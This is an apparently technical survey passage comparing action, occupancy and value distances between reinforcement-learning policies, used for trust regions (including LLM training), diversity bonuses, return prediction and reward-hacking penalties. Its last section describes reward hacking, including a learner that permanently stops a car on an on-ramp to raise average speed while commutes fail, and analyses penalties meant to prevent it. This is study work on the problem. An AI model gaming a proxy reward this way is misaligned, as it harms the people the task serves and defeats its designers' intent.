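*Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the theory behind TRPO uses the largest total variation distance between the two policies' action distributions across all states. Pinsker's inequality allows a limit on the KL divergence instead.

It isn't obvious that the limit should apply to actions. If we subtract the estimated gain from the true gain, which the performance difference lemma gives, the remaining error is

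1/(1 − γ) · Σₛ (d^μ(s) − d^π(s)) · Σₐ μ(a|s) · A^π(s,a)

This is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) times the occupancy distance, where ε is again the largest average advantage of μ in any state. Limiting the occupancy distance is therefore more direct. *Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization* (Pacchiano, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2019) proves that if the Wasserstein distance between two policies' counts of visits to each state is at most δ, the new policy's return is at least the estimate minus δ times the largest advantage.

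In the five-by-five grid, the two policies choose completely different actions at the door. Their average action distance, weighted by visits, is only 0.059, but their occupancy distance is 0.53. A limit of 0.1 on the average action distance would therefore allow the switch from one policy to the other, while the same limit on the occupancy distance would prevent it. A limit of 0.1 on the largest action distance in any state would also prevent it, because that distance is 1 here.

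The main argument for limiting the action distance is practical. It can be computed without new runs, which matters because a training method may check the limit after every small change to the network.

A limit on the value distance also blocks large improvements. If the limit is 0.1, the method must reject an update that would raise the value of every state by 1, however accurate the estimate of that gain is.

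### One grid with five actions

Zhang and colleagues tested all three distances as limits on policy changes in a grid designed by Kanervisto and colleagues. In each cell, one of the five actions moves the agent forward and earns a reward of 1, two do nothing, and two send the agent back to the start. These effects are assigned to the actions at random in each cell. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, so the maximum return is 25.

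In each round of training, the agent collected 4,096 samples and then updated its policy up to 100 times on batches of 64. If the policy's distance from the old policy exceeded the threshold, the agent stopped updating and collected new samples. Zhang and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times and, for each method, used the threshold that gave the best learning curve.

All three limits did better than no limit. The limit on action distance did best, but a limit on the largest total variation in any state did about as well. The results are learning curves, with no table of scores. Choosing each threshold by its learning curve may also make every method look somewhat better than it is.

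Zhang and colleagues explain the result by saying the action distance captures the essence of TRPO, while the other two leave out features of the action distribution. But the features that the transition distance leaves out don't matter in this grid, because it treats the two useless actions as the same and the two that send the agent back as the same, and the actions in each pair have the same rewards. One possible explanation is that any shift in the action probabilities, even a harmless one, is a sign that the network has changed a lot in response to a single set of samples.

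The task also favours the action distance because the agent receives its reward immediately. Kanervisto and colleagues set the discount factor γ to zero for this reason, and Zhang and colleagues, who rewrote parts of the same code, report no other value. With γ = 0, the learner ignores everything after the current step, so it treats being sent back to the start as no worse than standing still. The theoretical error bound, 2γε/(1 − γ)² times the action distance, is then zero for any policy. The limit must therefore have helped for some other reason, such as preventing the network from fitting one set of samples too closely.

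However, Kanervisto and colleagues built the grid to resemble the doorway case, in which some actions have large consequences and others have none, so it should have favoured a comparison of states. They still judged the limit on actions best suited to the task, although training with a limit based on a single Gaussian fitted to the visited states slowly reached the highest score. With a limit based on supervectors, the score rose quickly and then fell back.

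The state-based limits also needed extra data. Each check used five new episodes, totaling up to 125 steps, so 100 checks could take 12,500 steps, three times as many as the agent collected for learning. Kanervisto and colleagues conclude that these limits aren't yet practical during training.

The best threshold for the largest total variation was 0.4, which lets up to 40 per cent of the probability move to other actions in a single update. This is far looser than any limit derived from the theory for a long horizon. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method with no explicit limit on a distance, beat every limit that Kanervisto and colleagues tested. For each action the agent took, PPO removes the incentive to push the ratio μ(a|s)/π(a|s) beyond a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Kanervisto and colleagues attribute its lead partly to its 640 small updates per round, against at most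 100 for the other methods. The number of updates may therefore have mattered more than the choice of distance.

### How far apart are two motor commands?

Even if we limit how much the action distribution changes, we still have to choose a divergence. Suppose a policy draws a motor command from a normal distribution, and an update moves only the mean, by 0.1. The KL divergence between the old and new distributions is 0.1²/(2 × 0.1²) = 0.5 if the standard deviation is 0.1, and 50 if it is 0.01. The Wasserstein distance is 0.1 in both cases. A KL limit therefore becomes stricter as the policy becomes less random, even if a change of 0.1 in the command has the same small effect on the robot.

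Pacchiano and colleagues replaced the KL limit with a Wasserstein penalty in six simulated control tasks, with five runs per task. Their method outperformed TRPO with KL in all six. On a pendulum task, it reached 90 per cent of the best return in 777 seconds, compared with 3,720 seconds for an earlier method based on Wasserstein distances.

The theorem concerns visited states, but both methods in the experiment compared actions and differed only in the divergence they used. The results therefore don't show whether to compare actions or states. The improvement does suggest that how close two actions are matters when actions are amounts.

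### When a tenth of the actions change at once

Some successful training methods don't keep actions close. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied agents that choose the action they estimate to have the highest value. They measured the action distance with total variation over recently recorded states. In Atari games, a single update changed the chosen action in about 9 per cent of states for one agent and 6 per cent for another. They had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the action in 10 per cent of states, and the median guess was 1,000.

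At this rate, the action chosen in each state changes about a million times over the ten million updates of a typical training run. In the game Pong, each update still changed about 5 per cent of actions after the score had stopped improving.

With γ = 0.99, the bound on the occupancy distance stops being informative once the average action distance reaches about 0.01, yet the agents kept playing well at 0.1. One likely reason, as Schaul and colleagues point out, is that policies with very different actions can have the same values.

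Choosing the action with the highest estimated value also exaggerates small differences. If an agent estimates two actions at 5.00 and 4.99 and an update raises the second to 5.01, the action distance in that state jumps from 0 to 1, although the agent gains or loses almost nothing. The churn fell substantially under a variant of the training method that widened the gaps between action values. But most changes were not swaps between actions known to have the same effect.

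Churn can even help exploration. When Schaul and colleagues removed random exploratory moves, the agents still learned well in many games, because the changing policy tried enough different actions by itself. When they also made the agents act on an older copy of the network, refreshed only every 120,000 frames, performance collapsed in most games. An action limit strict enough to prevent churn might therefore remove useful exploration. This evidence comes from methods without a trust region, so TRPO and PPO may not benefit from the same amount of change.

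PPO has a related problem because its clip applies only to states in the current batch, while the network uses the same parameters to compute actions for all states. Suppose an update on one batch brings the ratio for an action in some state to 1.15, within the limit of 1.2. If the next batch doesn't contain that state but its update multiplies the action's probability by 1.1, the ratio becomes 1.265, and PPO doesn't detect that it exceeds the limit.

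To reduce such side effects, *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) added a penalty for changing the policy in a second, separately drawn batch of states. With networks four times the usual width, PPO's average return rose from 3,014 to 4,917 for a simulated four-legged robot and from 2,998 to 4,831 for a humanoid, over six runs each. The penalty is itself an action distance, but the weighting distribution now includes states that the update wasn't meant to affect.

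### Limits for language models

When a language model writes text, its state is the text so far and its action is the next token, a word or part of a word. The next state is the old text plus the new token, so different actions always lead to different states. The transition distance therefore equals the action distance when D is total variation or KL. Researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning don't have to choose between the two distances, and recent work is about which divergence to limit and how.

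PPO's ratio can be a poor measure of how much a policy has changed when the vocabulary has many thousands of tokens. If the probability of a rare token rises from 0.001 to 0.002, the ratio is 2 and the clip stops any further increase, although the probability has changed by only 0.001. If the probability of a common token falls from 0.9 to 0.75, the ratio is 0.83, which is within the usual range, but the change of 0.15 is 150 times as large.

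The ratio is related to total variation only on average. If we draw tokens from the old policy π, the average of |μ/π − 1| is Σ π · |μ/π − 1| = Σ |μ − π|, which is twice the total variation. A single token gives a very noisy estimate of this average. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore proposes DPPO, which measures the total variation or KL divergence between the whole distributions. DPPO blocks an update only if this divergence exceeds a threshold and the update would push the token's ratio further from 1.

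Two later papers also limit a divergence, but by different mechanisms. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) replaces the hard cut-off with a smooth penalty, which can pull the policy back once it is outside the trust region. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) objects that DPPO and similar methods still use the ratio of one sampled token to decide whether an update moves the policy away, and uses the divergence for this decision too.

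The limit also has to account for a difference that exists before any update. Training systems often use separate software to generate text and to update the model, and the two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* identifies this mismatch as another source of instability. All these limits restrict distance from the policy that generated the latest text, so the reference policy changes during training. A penalty against exploiting a flawed reward usually uses a fixed base policy as its reference instead.

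### Pushing policies apart

The opposite use of a distance is to find solutions that ordinary training would miss. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a point robot that loses reward at every step in proportion to its distance from a goal behind a barrier. Moving straight toward the goal improves the reward at first, but the robot then gets stuck at the barrier. To reach the goal, it must go around, which lowers its reward at first.

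An evolution strategy trained the robot. It makes random changes to the policy's parameters, runs each changed version and moves the parameters towards the versions that scored well. The score was the return plus a weight β times the distance from earlier policies. Each episode lasted 50 steps, the population had 50 members, and there were five trials.

Training with any of the three distances worked better than training for return alone, and the transition distance worked best. It performed about as well as the method of Pacchiano and colleagues, which compares the robot's final positions using a Wasserstein distance. The similar performance makes sense because the transition distance used here is the substitute based on pairs of successive states, which largely reflects where the robot went.

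At the barrier, an action distance rewards every new angle of pushing, even if the robot doesn't move. The value distance doesn't reward a new route that earns the same return, but it does reward a policy for performing worse than its predecessors. Zhang and colleagues write that the value comparison is "too fine" for this task, but this contradicts their theorem, so they presumably mean too coarse.

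Pacchiano and colleagues had tested their method on the point robot and on a simulated four-legged robot with a similar barrier. Of the methods they compared, only theirs got past the barrier in both tasks. For the four-legged robot, they compared the rewards still to come at each step instead of the final position. That result doesn't clearly show that comparing rewards alone is enough, because the reward at each step was the negative of the robot's distance from the goal, so the list of rewards recorded much of the robot's path.

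In a similar task, Kanervisto and colleagues found that rewarding distance between supervectors, or between single Gaussians, also helped the agent get around a wall. An agent that gets stuck at the wall earns 0.65, and the best route earns 3.7. Comparing final positions did slightly better, but the difference wasn't significant over ten repetitions.

### One new strategy at a time

These tests reward variety in order to find one good policy, whereas Fu and colleagues want a set of policies with different strategies. Training M policies together and requiring every pair to be at least δ apart would impose M(M − 1)/2 constraints at once. Their algorithm, State-based Intrinsic-reward Policy Optimization (SIPO), instead trains the policies one after another and requires each to differ only from those before it.

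Training policies one at a time could force later ones into poor solutions, because the earlier ones may rule out better solutions. Fu and colleagues prove that if we halve the required distance to δ/2, the total return is no lower than that of the best set of M policies that are all at least δ apart. By the triangle inequality, each policy we have already trained can be closer than δ/2 to at most one member of that set. When we train the i-th policy, the i − 1 earlier ones therefore rule out at most i − 1 members, so at least one of the i best members is still allowed. This means the i-th policy can earn at least as much as the i-th best member.

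The proof assumes that training finds the best allowed policy each time. In practice, the simpler sequential problem was also easier to solve. In a navigation task with five landmarks, sequential training found 4.5 of them on average, compared with 2.2 for joint training.

To train a new policy, SIPO adds a bonus to the ordinary reward for visiting states far from those of each earlier policy. The weight on this bonus adjusts itself, rising while the new policy is too close to the earlier one and falling once it is far enough away. One version of the bonus for being in state s is

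−(1/H) · average over s′ of exp(−‖s − s′‖²/2σ²)

where H is the length of the episode and s′ runs over the earlier policy's states. This is the Gaussian kernel again, so once the new policy is several kernel widths away, moving further brings no benefit. The other version is based on the Wasserstein distance and doesn't level off in this way. It trains a network to give high scores to the new policy's states and low scores to the earlier policy's, while limiting how steeply the score may change between nearby states. Both versions use the last four states together, so the order of events has some influence.

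### Results in locomotion, StarCraft and football

Fu and colleagues trained four policies for a simulated humanoid and measured how much the joint forces differed between them. The Wasserstein version of SIPO scored 0.71. The kernel version scored 0.53, as did RSPO, an earlier method that compares actions. Over five runs, the Wasserstein version had a standard deviation of 0.23, so its lead is uncertain. A humanoid's movements follow its actions closely, and Fu and colleagues had expected action-based measures to cause less trouble here.

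SIPO and RSPO were also compared in StarCraft, a strategy game, by how widely the states their policies visited were spread. On an easy map, the two versions of SIPO scored 0.038 and 0.036, against 0.032 for RSPO. On a hard map, the kernel version of SIPO scored 0.072, RSPO 0.070 and the Wasserstein version of SIPO 0.056. Both of the agent's units take part in the attack on these maps, so different actions usually have different effects. The score also favours SIPO because SIPO trains its policies to visit different states.

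Football is the clearest test because many actions have no effect on the attack. The table shows the number of different passing strategies, averaged over three runs, in a small match with three attackers and in two full-team scenarios.

| Method | Compares | Three attackers, 4 policies | Counterattack, 4 policies | Corner kick, 4 policies | Three attackers, 10 policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
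| SIPO, Wasserstein | States | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| SIPO, kernel | States | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SIPO with an action bonus | Actions | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.7 | – |
| DIPG | States | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| RSPO | Actions | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Ordinary training, repeated | Nothing | 2.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 | – |

Comparing the first and third rows is most informative because Fu and colleagues changed only the bonus between them. With three attackers, changing the bonus made little difference. With full teams, where most players can act without affecting the ball, the bonus that compares states led to clearly more strategies. In the small match, only SIPO found the "one-two", in which a player passes to a teammate, runs past the defender and receives the ball back.

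Results also depend on more than the distance. DIPG also compares visited states, using maximum mean discrepancy, but did no better than SIPO with an action bonus. Repeating ordinary training from different random starting points matched or beat RSPO in two of the three scenarios. When Fu and colleagues kept comparing states but fixed the weight on the bonus, the number of strategies with three attackers fell from 3.0 to 1.0, a much larger drop than switching to actions caused.

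### Why the two uses need different distances

For a trust region, a false merger is more serious than a false separation, which only makes the update smaller than it could have been. After a false merger, the method may accept an update whose estimated gain is badly wrong. The action distance is therefore a cautious choice, because it is the finest of the three.

When a method rewards distance, false separations do more damage than false mergers. Training favors the easiest way to increase the score, such as having the idle footballer act randomly. A false merger only makes the method miss some new strategies.

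An evolution strategy has to run every candidate policy to find its return, so it can record the visited states during those runs, whereas a trust-region method would need extra runs to collect them.

These arguments are stronger than the experiments behind them. Zhang et al. and Kanervisto et al. used the same grid for trust regions, so their results are hardly independent. Both papers also tested limits on policy updates with discrete moves and gradient-based training, but tested rewards for variety with continuous movement and an evolution strategy, so the use of the distance changed along with the task and the training method. Separating these influences would require limiting updates for the point robot and rewarding variety in the grid, with one training method and the same three distances for both.

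## Which distance helps predict the return of an untested policy?

Running a new policy to find its return can be slow or risky, especially on a robot. If we know the returns of many other policies, we can try to predict the new one's return from how far it is from each of them. A distance is useful for this if policies that are close under it have similar returns.

*Active Offline Policy Selection* (Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues, 2021) assumes that policies with similar actions earn similar returns. The method computes an action distance d over recorded states and treats two policies' returns as correlated in proportion to exp(−d/l), where l is a scale fitted to the data. A test run of one policy therefore also updates the predicted returns of similar policies. In three groups of simulated tasks, this method soon picked better policies than methods that used only recorded data or only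 test runs. But the assumption can fail badly. In leave-or-stay, two policies with an action distance of 0.01 earn returns of 100 and about 50.

In their 2022 preprint, Zhang and colleagues predict a new policy's return from the parameters of its network, without running the policy. They use this task to compare the action, transition and value distances.

### From a distance to an embedding

A policy embedding is a short vector that stands for a policy. Zhang and colleagues train one network, the encoder f, to turn a policy's parameters into an embedding, and a second network to predict the return from the embedding. For each pair of training policies, the alignment loss is

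( ‖f(π) − f(μ)‖ − η · d(π, μ) )²

where ‖·‖ is the straight-line distance between the two embeddings, d is the chosen policy distance and η is a scaling constant. The loss is zero when the embeddings are exactly as far apart as the policies, up to scale.

Three policies from the two-by-two room show why the choice of d matters. The northern route, the southern route and the policy that stays in SW are all equally far apart in actions, so their embeddings form an equilateral triangle. If we know only the returns of the northern route and the policy that stays, the southern route is equally close to both, and we can't tell from its position whether to expect a return of 8.1 or 0. If d is instead the average difference in value, the two routes share a single point and the policy that stays lies about 2 away.

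However, we don't know any of these distances for a new policy. The encoder has to infer the right position from the policy's parameters, and a distance may be hard to infer even if it would be ideal when known.

Tang, Meng and colleagues (2020) designed the encoder in *What About Inputing Policy in Value Function*. For each layer of the policy network, it passes each unit's incoming weights and bias through a small network shared by all units in that layer, then averages the results. It then joins the averages from all the layers into one vector. In the lunar lander task, this turns 1,410 parameters into an embedding of 256 numbers.

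Averaging discards the order of the units within a layer. This only partly solves the problem that swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but not the behaviour, because the swap also reorders the incoming weights of every unit in the next layer, and the small network there is sensitive to that order. At the output layer, discarding the order removes too much. If we swapped the lander's two outputs, so that the main engine received the side engines' commands and vice versa, the embedding would be the same although the craft would fly quite differently.

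### Two thousand policies per task

Zhang and colleagues built a collection of 2,000 policies for each of two tasks. In the double pendulum, a cart balances one pole on top of another, and in the lunar lander, a spacecraft has to land on a pad. They trained agents with PPO and saved policies throughout training. They then divided the range of returns into 50 intervals and drew 40 policies from each, so each collection contains as many poor policies as good ones. Finally, they ran every chosen policy 200 times to measure its return.

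The main experiment used 400 of the policies (20 per cent) for training and the rest for testing. In the easy case, the training policies came from the whole range of returns. In the hard case, they were the 400 with the lowest returns, so the network had to predict returns higher than any in its training data.

The kernel estimator computes each of the three distances from 1,000 pairs per policy. Each pair consists of a state and, depending on the distance, the action, the next state or the return. The pairs also reflect which states a policy visits, so even the value distance, which uses returns, can separate two policies with equal returns if they obtain them in different states.

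In the easy case, the distances performed almost identically:

| Task | Action | Transition | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | 0.0044 ± 0.0003 | 0.0044 ± 0.0003 | 0.0046 ± 0.0003 |
| Lunar lander | 0.0015 ± 0.0005 | 0.0015 ± 0.0004 | 0.0014 ± 0.0003 |

These are average errors on the test policies, with standard deviations over ten trials. The differences between the distances are smaller than the standard deviations, so the choice of distance hardly matters when the new policies resemble the old ones. Raw parameters, without any encoder, gave 0.0059 and 0.0018. With 80 per cent of the policies used for training, the gap between raw parameters and the encoders nearly vanished.

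### Predicting good policies from bad ones

The distances differ much more clearly in the hard case. As controls, the table also includes raw parameters and an encoder trained only to predict returns, without the alignment loss.

| Task and share used for training | Raw parameters | Returns only | Action | Transition | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 20% | 0.1592 | 0.1783 | 0.1812 | 0.1789 | 0.1320 |
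| Pendulum, 40% | 0.0684 | 0.0725 | 0.0843 | 0.0874 | 0.0584 |
| Pendulum, 80% | 0.0181 | 0.0135 | 0.0127 | 0.0158 | 0.0082 |
| Lander, 20% | 0.1898 | 0.0656 | 0.1365 | 0.0905 | 0.0473 |
| Lander, 40% | 0.1061 | 0.0322 | 0.0193 | 0.0215 | 0.0301 |
| Lander, 80% | 0.0102 | 0.0029 | 0.0035 | 0.0043 | 0.0032 |

With 20 per cent, the value distance had the lowest error in both tasks. In the pendulum, its lead over the other two distances was much larger than the standard deviations over five trials (0.0013 for action, 0.0045 for transition and 0.0093 for value). In the lander, its lead over the action distance was also much larger than the standard deviations (0.0367, 0.0402 and 0.0043, in the same order), but its lead over the transition distance was only about as large as those deviations. Raw parameters had a lower error than both the action and transition distances in the pendulum. In the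 lander, those two distances had higher errors than even an untrained encoder with random weights, whose error was 0.0729.

The reported errors appear to be mean squared errors on returns scaled to run from 0 to 1. If they are, always guessing the best return in the training set would give an error of about 0.213 with 20 per cent, 0.120 with 40 per cent and 0.013 with 80 per cent. The action and transition distances do only slightly better than this guess in the pendulum with 20 per cent, and the transition distance does worse with 80 per cent. Even the value distance, with an error of 0.1320, is typically wrong by about 36 per cent of the whole range in the hardest pendulum case. Zhang and colleagues report that the predictions in the hard case are generally too low, as we would expect from a network trained only on poor policies.

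They write that the advantage of the action and transition distances over other methods gradually emerges as the training set grows. Their tables clearly support this only for the lander with a 40 per cent training set, where these two distances had lower errors than every other method. For the pendulum with a 40 per cent training set, the two distances had the highest errors of the seven methods tested. With 80 per cent, both had higher errors than the value distance in each task, though the lander results for the action and value distances are too close to separate them.

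The fall in error from row to row isn't due to the amount of data alone. A larger training share leaves only the very best policies for testing, and their returns are closer to those in the training set. The networks also trained for ten times as many epochs with an 80 per cent share as with a 20 per cent share.

### Does the value distance win because it is trained on returns?

The value distance compares returns, so its success at predicting a return could be almost circular. If d were simply the difference in J, a perfect embedding could place all the policies along a line in order of return, and the alignment loss would restate the prediction task.

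But the encoder was trained on the same returns with the other two distances, because the preprint's experiments always use the prediction error as well as the alignment loss. The "returns only" control used the returns too, yet with 20 per cent its errors were about a third higher than the value distance's in the pendulum and almost 40 per cent higher in the lander. Training on returns is therefore not enough to explain the value distance's lower errors.

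The control isn't quite fair, though, because it learns from one average return per policy, while the value distance also uses 1,000 pairs of states and returns. A better control would predict the returns from all those states without aligning any distances. Until someone runs it on the same policies, we can't tell how much of the lead comes from the alignment and how much from the extra information about returns.

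### Actions or future states on a robot

A separate test leaves returns out of the representation. In *π2vec*, Scarpellini, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) represent a policy by its successor features, the expected discounted sum of features of the states it visits. They estimate these from recorded data, without running the policy, and then fit a linear model that predicts returns from them. They compare this representation with one that lists the policy's actions in a fixed set of states.

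Rank correlation measures how well each method ranked policies it had not been trained on, where 1 means a perfect ranking and −1 a reversed one. For a real robot inserting a gear, using the actions gave −0.545 and using the best successor features gave 0.618. For a real robot stacking blocks, the two were about equal, at 0.785 and 0.775.

Scarpellini and colleagues use two policies that both act at random to explain the weakness of comparing policies by their actions. The two policies produce different lists of actions, although their behaviour doesn't differ in any meaningful way. The same problem arose with the idle footballer.

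The choice of features matters as much as the decision to compare states. Features from an untrained image network gave a correlation of −0.207 for the gear, and the six sets of features gave correlations from 0.030 to 0.775 for the blocks. Quoting the best set favours successor features, because someone with a new task has to choose the features before knowing which work best. The study supports comparing future states over comparing actions in some robot tasks, but it doesn't include an embedding based on the value distance.

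### Policy embeddings inside PPO

The 2026 version by Zhang and colleagues tests the distances differently, by using the embeddings to improve training. PPO normally trains a value network V(s) for the current policy and has to correct it each time the policy changes. Tang and colleagues gave the network the policy's embedding as a second input, so it can learn the values of many past policies and make a first estimate for the next one.

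Suppose an update changes the true values by 5, and the network's error is 1 for the old policy and 3 for the new one. The old policy's estimate would be wrong by at least 4 for the new policy, so the new estimate is a better starting point. Tang and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the two errors add up to no more than the change in value.

Zhang and colleagues kept this method but trained the encoder with the alignment loss. The table gives the highest average return during training, over ten trials. It shows full standard deviations, which are double the half deviations that Zhang and colleagues report. For comparison, it also includes a contrastive embedding, which learns to tell individual policies apart without using any of the three distances.

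| Task | Plain PPO | Contrastive | Action | Transition | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,621 ± 408 | 3,725 ± 697 | 3,341 ± 251 | 3,750 ± 513 | 3,935 ± 460 |
| Hopper | 1,639 ± 494 | 2,351 ± 462 | 2,220 ± 441 | 2,315 ± 304 | 2,450 ± 305 |
| Walker2d | 1,505 ± 524 | 2,038 ± 631 | 2,160 ± 325 | 2,180 ± 333 | 2,213 ± 373 |
| Ant | 2,835 ± 233 | 4,019 ± 325 | 3,835 ± 531 | 3,868 ± 573 | 3,980 ± 224 |
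| Double pendulum | 9,344 ± 22 | 9,355 ± 1 | 9,358 ± 2 | 9,358 ± 4 | 9,420 ± 4 |
| Lunar lander | 219 ± 11 | 239 ± 7 | 236 ± 5 | 239 ± 6 | 241 ± 5 |

All three distances improved on plain PPO in every task, and in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the gains were larger than the spreads. The differences between the distances were less certain. The value distance's lead over the transition distance was within the spreads in every task except the double pendulum, where it was clear but less than 1 per cent. Its lead over the action distance clearly exceeded the spreads only in HalfCheetah and the double pendulum. In Ant, a four-legged robot, the contrastive embedding scored 39 points higher than the value distance, also well within the spreads.

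Still, the value distance ranked first of the three distances in all six tasks. If the distances were equally good and the tasks independent, the probability of this would be 1 in 729. This consistency is better evidence for the value distance than the gap in any one of the four walking and running tasks.

The comparison with earlier embeddings is weaker. The results for plain PPO and the older embeddings are identical to those Tang and colleagues published in 2020, so they were probably copied rather than rerun. Tang and colleagues also tested embeddings computed from state-action pairs, which the 2026 table omits. One of these reached 2,577 in Hopper, above the value distance's 2,450.

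One of the older embeddings helps address the question of circularity, because its encoder trains directly on the error in predicted values from all visited states, much like the control missing from the preprint. Training with it gave a return of 3,171 in HalfCheetah, against 3,935 with the value distance, and a lower return in all six tasks. This suggests that matching distances helps in its own right, although the two sets of results probably come from separate runs. The experiment also measures return after training rather than the value network's accuracy, so better predictions are only the likely reason for the gains.

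### When raw parameters work

Tang and colleagues also gave the value network the policy's raw parameters. The return fell to 317 in Walker2d and −22 in the lunar lander, far below plain PPO. But in *Massively Scaling Explicit Policy-conditioned Value Functions*, Bohlinger and Peters (2025) used a network that predicted returns from raw parameters well enough to guide training in their own version of Ant. Replacing the parameters with the policy's actions in 200 learned states made the results worse.

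The difference may come from the policies. Bohlinger and Peters used 4,096 slightly altered copies of one network at a time and limited the size of the weights. Hidden units keep their positions in such copies, so copies with similar parameters usually behave similarly. This isn't true of policies from separate training runs.

### From transitions to values

The preprint recommended the transition distance in general, partly because it had a lower error than the action distance in the hard case with 20 per cent of the policies. In the pendulum task the difference was only 0.0023, and with 40 and 80 per cent of the policies the action distance had the lower error in both tasks. For predicting returns, the preprint's results already favoured the value distance. The 2026 version recommends the value distance for this use, which fits both sets of experiments better.

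The recommendation assumes that we know the reward, because policies with equal returns under one reward may have very different returns under another. In *From Parameters to Behaviors*, Tenedini, Zamboni and colleagues (2025) therefore build an embedding before any reward is known. They would like the embedding to preserve the occupancy measure over state-action pairs, but they match actions instead, because this doesn't require running the policies and the action distance bounds the occupancy distance.

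*Learning Policy Representations for Steerable Behavior Synthesis* (Li, Rozada and Ribeiro, 2026) combines the two approaches for tasks with several known rewards. Its method uses one shared embedding, from which a decoder can recover the policy's actions, and a separate projection of that embedding for each reward. Within each projection, training places policies with similar returns closer together than policies with very different returns, so two policies can be close under one reward and far apart under another.

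## Which distance keeps a policy from exploiting a flawed reward?

The difference between two rewards matters most when the designer wrote down one but wanted the other. In one traffic simulator, a learner controls a few cars among human drivers. The designer wants short commutes (the true reward) but rewards high average speed (the proxy). The learner stops a car on the on-ramp permanently, so highway traffic flows freely but the drivers behind that car never arrive. The proxy reward rises while the true reward collapses, which is called reward hacking.

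The usual guard is a base policy whose behaviour people already accept. Training maximises the proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from it. For language models, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form:

maximise average of [ proxy reward of reply y to prompt x ] − λ · KL( π(·|x), b(·|x) )

Here b is the base policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The KL term is an action distance.

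A value distance would be little use as a penalty. Nobody can compute the true values, and a penalty based on proxy values would discourage real improvement, as it does in a trust region. That leaves distances that compare the policies' actions and distances that compare their occupancy.

### A proxy that is right about familiar behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from how designers choose a proxy reward, which is to imagine ordinary behaviour and pick something that tracks their goal there. Among human drivers, for example, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. A proxy is r-correlated if it has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward over the state-action pairs the base policy visits. The two rewards may differ by any amount in pairs the base policy never reaches.

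Learned rewards fit this definition too. If a reward model's mean squared error on the base policy's behaviour is at most 20 per cent of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least 0.8.

Under one definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This threshold is clear but depends on the base policy, so a policy can beat a poor base and still behave badly.

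### Why occupancy gives a guarantee

Let the "gain" in a reward be the policy's average reward per discounted step minus the base policy's, in units of that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) )

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures over state-action pairs, Σ (d^π − d^b)²/d^b. The new policy must not visit any pair that the base policy never visits, since χ² would then be infinite.

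The proof starts by rescaling both rewards so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The error, defined as the proxy reward minus r times the true reward, then has mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under that policy. Moving to another policy changes only how much weight each pair receives. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this reweighting can shift the mean of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The proxy gain therefore exceeds r times the true gain by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), and rearranging gives the theorem.

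Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. If χ² is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If the policy has to move further for the same proxy gain and χ² is 4, the bound falls to (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, which no longer guarantees a positive true gain.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive the worst case exactly:

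true gain ≥ r · proxy gain − √(1 − r²) · √( χ² − (proxy gain)² )

In the first example this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.5 to 0.8. In the second it hardly changes anything, giving −0.24.

Neither bound guarantees that improvement is possible. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every r there is a task in which some policy improves both rewards, but their bound is zero or less for every policy. Someone who follows the bound strictly would then stay with the base policy, which is safe but brings no improvement. For every r there is also a task in which maximising the bound leads to the best possible policy.

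### Why an action penalty gives none

As in leave-or-stay, a small change in actions can change where the agent spends most of its time. Laidlaw and colleagues use this to prove that penalising differences in actions can fail to prevent exploitation. Their result covers any penalty that averages an f-divergence between action distributions (a family that includes KL, chi-squared and total variation) over the new policy's visits, then applies a strictly increasing function that is zero at zero. For every such penalty and every r between 0 and 1, there is a task where some policy scores better than the base policy on the penalised proxy but earns less true reward.

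Their task has four states. The agent can't leave A or B, and both the true and proxy rewards are 1 in A and −1 in B. In C the true reward is 1 and the proxy is −1, and in D these values are swapped. The agent can move from C to D but never back. Let r be 0.5 and γ be 0.99. The base policy leaves C with probability 0.01 per step and spends 37.5 per cent of its discounted time in each of A and B, and 12.5 per cent in each of C and D.

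A second policy leaves C with probability 0.02. Its share of time in C falls to 8.3 per cent, so the average proxy reward rises by 0.083 and the average true reward falls by 0.083. We can now compare two penalties, both with the weight from the theorem, √(1 − r²) = 0.87:

| Penalty, using the root of chi-squared | Size | Proxy gain minus penalty |
|---|---|---|
| On actions | 0.025 | 0.058 |
| On occupancy | 0.144 | −0.061 |

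An optimiser would choose the harmful policy under the action penalty but not under the occupancy penalty. A larger weight on the action penalty would fix this case. But if we then moved γ closer to 1 and shrank both leaving probabilities in proportion to 1 − γ, the action penalty would tend to zero while the share of time in C would still fall by about a third.

In the theorem, the penalty is fixed before the task is chosen. Someone who already knows the horizon can raise the weight to match. With total variation as the action distance, the weight in this example would have to be about 100, the length of the horizon. At that weight, changing one action in a hundred in every state incurs a penalty of one unit of reward per step, even if the change has no effect. An action penalty can therefore prevent hacking, but it may have to prevent nearly every other change in behavior too.

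### Slightly less insulin

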